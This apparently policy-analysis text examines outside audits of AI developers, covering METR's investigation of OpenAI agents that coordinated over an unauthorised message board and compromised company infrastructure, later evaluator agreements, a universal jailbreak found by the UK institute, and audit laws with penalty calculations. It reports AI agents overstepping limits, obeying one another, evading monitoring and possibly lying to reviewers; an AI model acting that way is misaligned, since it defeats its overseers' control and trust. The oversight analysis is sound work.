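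The researchers checked OpenAI's selection of material. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. They noted in a private report that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI responded by providing 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR then randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

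Checking a sample of messages against transcripts is a practical way to detect withheld records. If OpenAI had left out 300 of the 1,200 agents, and those agents had written as many messages each as the others, about 25 of the 100 sampled messages would have had no matching transcript. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so it could have altered both, but it would have had to keep the changes consistent across thousands of messages. The technique works for any reviewer that can get two records of the same events.

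A developer's consent does not help reviewers with events outside the agreed period. OpenAI set that period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise the company's own infrastructure after 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists these events as out of scope in a summary of the work. The researchers also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's 38-page account covered the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's 91 pages covered the attack.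 The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of most of the incident.

The day before the researchers arrived, METR published its view of what such an inquiry should cover. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to ask what motives drove the agents' misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but much less of where that reasoning came from. For example, one OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but investigating this was out of scope.

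The outside researchers also could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This prevented the outside researchers from testing how the model would have acted in slightly different circumstances, though it may have been a sensible safety measure.

Some mistakes came from a lack of time rather than from restrictions. The word PHASEONE kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the researchers first thought it named a stage of a joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it usually referred to a particular agent, which had organised much of the work. Nobody had hidden this from them, but they had needed more time with the material and with the people who knew it. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming.

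The visitors used AI agents to analyse the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. METR could not rule out that the model had lied to it. A longer inquiry would have let people check more of this work, though perhaps never all of it.

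OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be quoted verbatim. METR paraphrased some of the others. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

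METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators after a serious accident. This concern affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its findings. A reviewer that depends on developers' consent may therefore soften its public account even when it has learned everything it wanted to know.

A separate exercise at OpenAI the same summer gave reviewers deeper access, but less was made public. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the company's monitoring of its agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and their company laptops stayed on the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI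 received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside reviewers more permanent access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down, and the company pledged to let independent evaluators work inside it with employee-level access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

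The accord commits companies to less than the pledges did. A company could presumably comply by hiring an outside auditor by the end-of-year deadline and showing it only a few documents. The accord and the pledges are both voluntary, so evaluators' access depended on the contracts they could negotiate.

The negotiations were difficult. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

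The six METR employees at Anthropic received company laptops and office space but had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

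Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work is fairly similar, but METR entered Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas bank inspectors' authority doesn't depend on the bank's consent.

METR's terms are also exceptional within Anthropic's three-tier system, where it is the only evaluator at the top. At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Evaluators at the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can contest.

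### A conclusion without most of its evidence

On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on research that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The report's redactions show how much a developer may remove even when it welcomes the reviewer. They don't directly test the October terms, because Anthropic had started this project before the agreement on embedded evaluators and treated it as separate.

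METR studied data on training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, they were improving 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, but considered this number very uncertain.

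Access affected the result. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times in the system card for a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which outsiders could not have tested without access. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company.

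Readers can't check most of this. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could publish its overall judgement and say that the judgement rested on redacted material. A German translation, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

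Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He added that METR had formed its conclusions completely independently and that he shared many of them.

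McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the details out of a public report, but it doesn't explain why only METR should see them. A second evaluator, or a government office that can keep secrets, could read the same evidence and judge whether METR interpreted it sensibly. A second opinion would have been valuable because METR reported that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

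### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the statements Mowshowitz quotes, each assessor gets access to the internal resources its work requires, which may include early versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope beforehand.

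Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside models and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some lessons.

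The table compares these terms with Anthropic's agreement with METR, as Reuters, UA.News, Mowshowitz and Boise State Public Radio describe them.

| | Anthropic and METR, 15 October | OpenAI and its four assessors, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | METR chooses what to assess among Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a defined topic; METR sets priorities within one training run |
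| Duration | Reuters reports no end date | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems open to view | Roughly those of Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data and monitoring records for each topic; no internal Slack |
| Interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Mostly with employees whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
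| Redaction right | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's. METR can follow an unexpected finding from one part of the company to another, whereas a Transluce researcher who finds a security problem while studying alignment tests may have no agreed way to pursue it. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

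Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In this respect, the terms are better than critics sometimes suggest. Apollo can also describe how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

The rule on interviews is more worrying. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a whole weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds logs that confirm it. If it finds none and OpenAI won't attest to the claim, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it makes interviews more useful for finding leads than as evidence.

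Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

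Critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise rather than with earlier practice. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly and, ideally, to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The agreements are a real improvement on six days of visits, but they do not provide employee-level access in the ordinary sense.

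### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made the question of whom evaluators can talk to more urgent. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, according to Boise State Public Radio. Someone in that role could explain details to investigators, such as the fact that PHASEONE is a name.

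Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni blame their contacts with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and cites a breach of its policies on sensitive information. A company that lets outsiders into its offices needs rules about what employees may tell them. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and an employee who ignores such rules can do harm even with good intentions. OpenAI's explanation could therefore be true even if all three researchers were trying to improve the review.

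The researchers say OpenAI was already retreating from its promise. Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Korbak called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. All three argue that the November arrangements let the company easily hide what it wants to. They have reason to be angry with their former employer, but they also know from experience how it handles outside reviewers.

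An engineer who does not know exactly why Korbak lost his job has good reason to say less than the rules allow, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Government testers without powers

The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models by agreement. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to enter voluntary agreements with the institute and its American counterpart. The British institute's 2026 work on GPT-5.5 shows both the skill of such testers and the weakness of their position. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around OpenAI's safeguards, that would have given users access to the model's hacking abilities.

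OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute had examined the safeguards before OpenAI changed them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable to properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. That conclusion is a little harsh, since the outside testers' results count for something, but OpenAI hired those testers and reported their findings itself.

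This was not a refusal, and outright refusals are hard to find on the public record, partly because any company that used METR's silent exit would have left no trace. Developers also have little need to refuse openly when they can agree to a narrower review or supply a model late. OpenAI's footnote about the scope of METR's assessment is unusually clear evidence that a company granted a request only in part.

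### What a statute could change

Many of these limits come from contract terms that a legislature could replace. A law could make the review cover the whole company and let the reviewer decide what is relevant. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could then have traced the agents' behaviour back to May and forward past 13 July. A law could also let reviewers stay until they had answered their questions, or give them a permanent office like METR's. It could require a company to submit the final version of a model's safeguards early enough for testing. It could also require companies to take part, so that none could leave silently.

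Legislation could also regulate redaction, though with more difficulty. A statute could list the permitted grounds, require a public note of every redaction and send the complete report to a regulator. Under such a law, officials reading METR's November report could have seen the evidence that Anthropic withheld from its competitors. The public would still have had to trust someone's judgement, but it could have compared the regulator's with METR's. The audit laws already passed in American states and the European Union may do some of this, depending on their wording and penalties.

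Reviewers' ignorance is harder to fix by law. METR's researchers misread PHASEONE even though they had the messages and cooperative staff nearby. At an unwilling company, they would have had the same messages but fewer people to correct them. A law can give reviewers more time, more staff and several records to compare, and the sample of 100 messages shows how much they can then verify alone. But that test worked because the reviewers already knew the message board existed. Reviewers who don't know that a record exists can find it only by chance or through someone inside the company.

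A law could guarantee private interviews, abolish lists of approved employees, and state plainly what staff may tell an auditor without committing misconduct. Clear rules on disclosure would have removed much of the uncertainty around the OpenAI dismissals. Even under such a law, though, Plainfield's engineers could answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything.

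## What AI audit laws can compel and what refusal costs

None of Illinois, California or the European Union guarantees reviewers private interviews with staff or the freedom to pursue a lead anywhere in the company. Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to undergo audits, and the first are not due until 2028. California has rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The European Union lets its own officials examine models and can fine a company that refuses them access. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would have the federal government license the organisations that review the largest developers.

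| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer; the largest must use licensed organisations | The European Commission appoints officials or outside experts |
| What the reviewer sees or assesses | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Whatever the two sides agree | Safety framework, governance, monitoring and repairs | Documents, the model itself and source code |
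| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Auditors' registration details | Assessment reports go to the Commerce Department | The Act requires no public evaluation report |
| Cost of refusal | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None | Emergency limits on a model that poses imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |
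| Start | 1 January 2028 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | One year after enactment | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly outside audit. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known companies it covers, both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

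The developer chooses its auditor, so after a harsh report it can hire a different one the following year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bans payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between the two sides. The auditor must be competent but needs no licence.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mostly means whether it has published a safety framework and followed it. Suppose Plainfield promises in its framework to ask each new model ten questions about biological weapons. An auditor who finds that Plainfield asked all ten might have to report compliance, even if a competent biologist would have asked 500. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, so a good auditor could point out that ten questions are too few, but the Act does not require Plainfield to write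 a better test.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they would slow down work like METR's comparison of a thousand transcripts at OpenAI. The access clause does not list interviews or use of the model. An auditor could argue that it can't check a safeguard without trying it, and a developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only paperwork.

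Lawyers may narrow access further. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. Plainfield could have its lawyers run every incident investigation and then withhold their conclusions as privileged. Privilege does not generally cover the underlying facts, so the auditor could still demand the original logs if it knew about the incident.

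Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can still redact material if they ask for more. These rules are weaker than requiring the developer to send the complete report to a regulator. However, the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, so a court could later order it to hand that copy over.

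The Act does better on models the public never sees. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Plainfield's experimental model, which tried to switch off its own monitoring, might qualify. But Plainfield, which reads every rule narrowly, would be the first to judge whether the model used deception and whether the risk had materially grown.

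Employees could correct that judgement, and the Act protects those who handle safety incidents if they report a serious catastrophic danger or a violation. The protection covers reports to state and federal officials and to certain people inside the company, but the Act does not mention reports to the auditor. An engineer who speaks privately to the auditor, as nursing home staff did with Braithwaite's inspectors, is therefore less clearly protected than one who calls the attorney general. A legislature could close this gap with a short amendment that adds the auditor.

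A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (September 2026). Anthropic backed the bill, and OpenAI backed a narrower version.

### California

SB 813 is now law, although some essays written before September 2026 call it a failed bill. California's Secretary of State recorded it in the year's statutes on 9 September, together with AB 1405. But SB 813 does not compel developers to do anything. One clause rules out any requirement to engage an independent verification organisation, or to undergo an audit, as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state.

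SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify for official designation. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also set procedures for suspending auditors, for instance over conflicts of interest or careless cybersecurity. Each auditor will report yearly on its methods and funding, but the statute does not require it to publish its findings about any company.

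AB 1405 regulates the auditors more closely. From 2029, anyone selling an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law must first register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, which rules out the pending job offer in Bak-Coleman's story about the brother and sister. The legislature dropped a rule from an earlier draft that would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, so an auditor who signs a favourable report can still hope for an offer the following week.

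The statute's most useful rule requires the auditor to tell the company in writing which matters it could not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. If a developer withholds its incident logs, the auditor must disclose this in the report, which makes a partial refusal harder to hide. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and the statute doesn't require the company to publish it. The report will also omit any gaps the auditor didn't notice. The penalties apply to the auditor, which can lose its registration, but not to a developer that denies the auditor access.

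On 18 September, Governor Newsom moved the deadline for the verification criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and required key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* explains. In the order, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave as one reason the revelations that AI agents had worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. He did not make audits compulsory, but asked officials to recommend by 16 November whether the law should.

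The options would completely change California's scheme. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists a requirement that frontier companies host a verification organisation in their laboratories, and another that outsiders verify the safety documents companies already file. On 18 November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In early December, Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reported that Newsom planned another order to let agencies put new AI rules into effect sooner. Until the legislature acts, a developer in California can decline an audit without breaking the law.

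### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would require a yearly compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period would also need an assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation.

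A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while an assessment judges whether the framework is good enough. A licensed assessor could tell Plainfield that ten questions about biological weapons are too few, even if Plainfield had promised only ten. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law.

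The bill's test of adequacy is loose, however. A company's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could disagree enormously about both, and an unwilling developer could use that disagreement to contest almost any unfavourable assessment.

The licensing rules could do more to expose concealment. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a reviewer's licence if models the reviewer had verified were inadequately protected. The reviewer could keep its licence by proving that it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer failed to carry out. If a developer hid a dangerous fault, the reviewer could not prove this and might lose its licence for believing the developer. Reviewers would therefore have a strong reason to distrust narrow answers and look for systems nobody had mentioned.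 Some might instead refuse to work for secretive companies, leaving those companies without a reviewer.

The bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. This authority covers dangerous models more than uncooperative companies. A developer that refuses its assessor might have a safe model, and the Secretary would struggle to prove otherwise without the assessment.

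### The European Union's own inspectors

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act give the European Commission, the EU's executive, its own powers over general-purpose models, but the Act does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts and request source code and access to the model through an API or deeper technical means.

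Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission uses these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This resembles the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite, with conversation at the bottom and removal from the market at the top.

A developer risks a fine under Article 101 if it intentionally or negligently refuses access to a model, ignores a request for information, or supplies information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The penalty for incomplete or misleading information comes closer than anything in the American laws to covering Plainfield's narrow answers. If the Commission asked for all incidents in which a model resisted monitoring, Plainfield would risk a fine by mentioning only the customer versions, but the same answer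 would be complete if the Commission had asked only about those versions.

Plainfield would notice another weakness in the Act, which applies mainly to models on the EU market and exempts pre-market research and development. It therefore probably doesn't cover an experimental model that only engineers use, even though that is the model that most needs examining. Illinois explicitly covers internal use, but its penalties are much lighter than the EU's.

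### The code that developers may decline to sign

The AI Act states developers' duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can decline to sign any of it, but must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

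The Commission's August 2025 list of the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The safety chapter commits signatories to test their most capable models and to have qualified outsiders evaluate them too. The two main exceptions to outside evaluation are for a model at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. A reluctant signatory could use either exception, though it would have to defend its reasoning to the AI Office.

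Signing the code has made less difference than the dispute over it suggested. The Commission promised signatories more legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden, and warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. It may also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine, but it could not fine anyone during the code's first year. Several signatories had used outside testers before the code existed, so their continued use of them is poor evidence that signing changed their behaviour.

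Meta's refusal shows more about what a mandate can do without acceptance. Meta publicly rejected the code but remained subject to the same Act as everyone else. The Commission can request information from Meta or demand access to its models even if it never signs the code. Refusal may even bring Meta more scrutiny, because the Commission has to find out how it complies, whereas signatories have already said how they intend to.

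### Constitutional limits in the United States

American legislatures face limits that the Commission does not. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an electrical and plumbing company who had refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working areas without a warrant. But the Court also made such warrants easy to obtain. An agency needs no evidence of a particular violation if it selects businesses under a general plan with neutral criteria. A plan to inspect every frontier developer once a year would probably meet that test.

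Some industries have less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because junkyards were closely regulated. The government can inspect such an industry without a warrant only if it has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits their time, place and scope.

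Frontier AI would not easily fit this exception. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could reasonably argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk. But the industry has had little regulation so far, and a court might hesitate to call it closely regulated based on a law passed the year before.

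In *Patel*, the Court objected that a hotel owner who refused a demand could be arrested on the spot, without first being able to challenge it before a neutral decision-maker. A legislature can meet this objection by letting developers challenge a demand before they face a penalty. The Fourth Amendment therefore delays reviewers more than it stops them, but a delay of several weeks matters if a company plans to release a model within days. The delay also makes surprise inspections harder, and those give a company the least time to prepare.

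Constitutional limits on document demands also help a secretive company, because they make it even harder for an auditor to obtain records it doesn't know about. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court held that an agency's subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant and specific. A demand for the incident log for March easily meets this standard, but a company could challenge a demand for everything that bears on safety.

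The Fourth Amendment may apply to an audit even when a private auditor conducts it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways gave workers under federal rules as government searches. Illinois's audit law is less vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge because the developer chooses its auditor and lets it in. If the developer refuses, the attorney general has to sue, and a judge hears the developer's objections before the developer pays anything.

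Developers may also object that a law forces them to speak. Courts usually accept rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, a principle from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Opinions are harder to compel, and in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* against parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. The same year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it found that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

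A developer could argue that whether its model poses a catastrophic risk is also a matter of opinion. The states could answer that they want to know whether a product can help kill people, which has little to do with anyone's views on hate speech. This answer seems strong for test results and incident logs but is weaker for Illinois's requirement that a company post an auditor's criticism on its own website. The state could avoid most of this difficulty by publishing the report itself. It would still have to protect trade secrets, because under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep.

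Congress could also block state audit laws, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have pre-empted certain state AI laws and imposed third-party audits and potential civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Obernolte's office says the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would create one national standard for audits and reporting to prevent a patchwork of state rules. If Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin.

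A federal standard could improve on the state duty it replaced, since the bill would require testing whether safety frameworks are adequate. It could also leave a gap if it cancelled the state duty at once but federal audits started a year later. Illinois has prepared for a federal standard by letting developers satisfy the state if they meet one it recognises as at least equivalent. In December 2025, President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute, so the task force has to win in court.

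### What refusal would cost

Suppose that keeping a reviewer out is worth $50 million to a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. Suppose also that the developer cares only about money, that any penalty would be the legal maximum, and that it would have to pay promptly. An outright refusal is open, so nobody has to detect it, and the developer needs to estimate only the probability of being punished. Refusal stops being profitable when that probability multiplied by the penalty reaches $50 million.

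Illinois's highest penalty for one repeated violation is $3 million, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns in about 40 minutes. If refusing saved the company $50 million, it would come out $47 million ahead even if punishment were certain. In the EU, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $1.2 billion, so refusing would no longer be profitable once the probability of being fined reached about 4.2 per cent.

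The next table shows that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Its discounted rows use the same values as the earlier example of a company deciding whether to evade its audits.

| Case | Penalty, in today's money | Probability at which refusal stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, one repeated violation | $3 million | None; even certain punishment is too cheap |
| Illinois, 18 violations | $52 million | 96 per cent |
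| EU, maximum fine | $1.2 billion | 4.2 per cent |
| EU, fine of 0.5 per cent of revenue | $200 million | 25 per cent |
| EU, maximum fine after four years, next year's dollar worth 90 cents | $787 million | 6.4 per cent |
| EU, maximum fine after four years, next year's dollar worth 50 cents | $75 million | 67 per cent |
| EU, maximum fine and $1 billion in lost profit | $2.2 billion | 2.3 per cent |

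The Illinois result depends on how a court counts violations. The Act caps penalties "per violation" but doesn't define a violation. A company that refuses its audit also fails to publish the summary, publish the report and send it to the state, so the attorney general might claim four violations. With the first capped at $1 million and the others at $3 million each, the penalties would total up to $10 million. If each day of refusal counted separately, 18 days would be enough to make refusal cost the company more than it saved. But a court might well reject a daily count, because the legislature specified one elsewhere in the Act, in the $1,000-a-day penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement.

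It is also uncertain whether blocking an auditor is a separate offence in Illinois. The Act's list of punishable failures includes not having an audit as the Act requires, but does not mention refusing an auditor access. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary documents is not the audit the Act requires. The company could reply that it hired an auditor, received a report and published it on time.

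The EU calculation depends on time, as the two discounted rows show. The maximum fine also depends on the company's revenue in the preceding financial year. With revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million and the threshold would be 8.3 per cent.

Disobeying an injunction, a court order to admit the reviewer, could cost a company more than any of these fines, because contempt fines can grow until the company complies. The Illinois Act does not expressly provide for injunctions. It does preserve remedies under other laws, so the attorney general might still ask for one, but a judge might conclude that the legislature chose fines instead.

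Losing a market could also cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose European customers bring in $8 billion a year, and a three-month withdrawal would cost the company $1 billion in profit on top of the fine. Refusal would then stop being profitable once the chance of being penalised reached 2.3 per cent, assuming withdrawal was as likely as the fine. Withdrawal would probably be less likely, because the Commission would have to take the model away from European hospitals and businesses that use it. Illinois has a rule similar to market exclusion, which bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. But the penalty is $1,000 a day, so a developer could ignore the rule for a year for $365,000.

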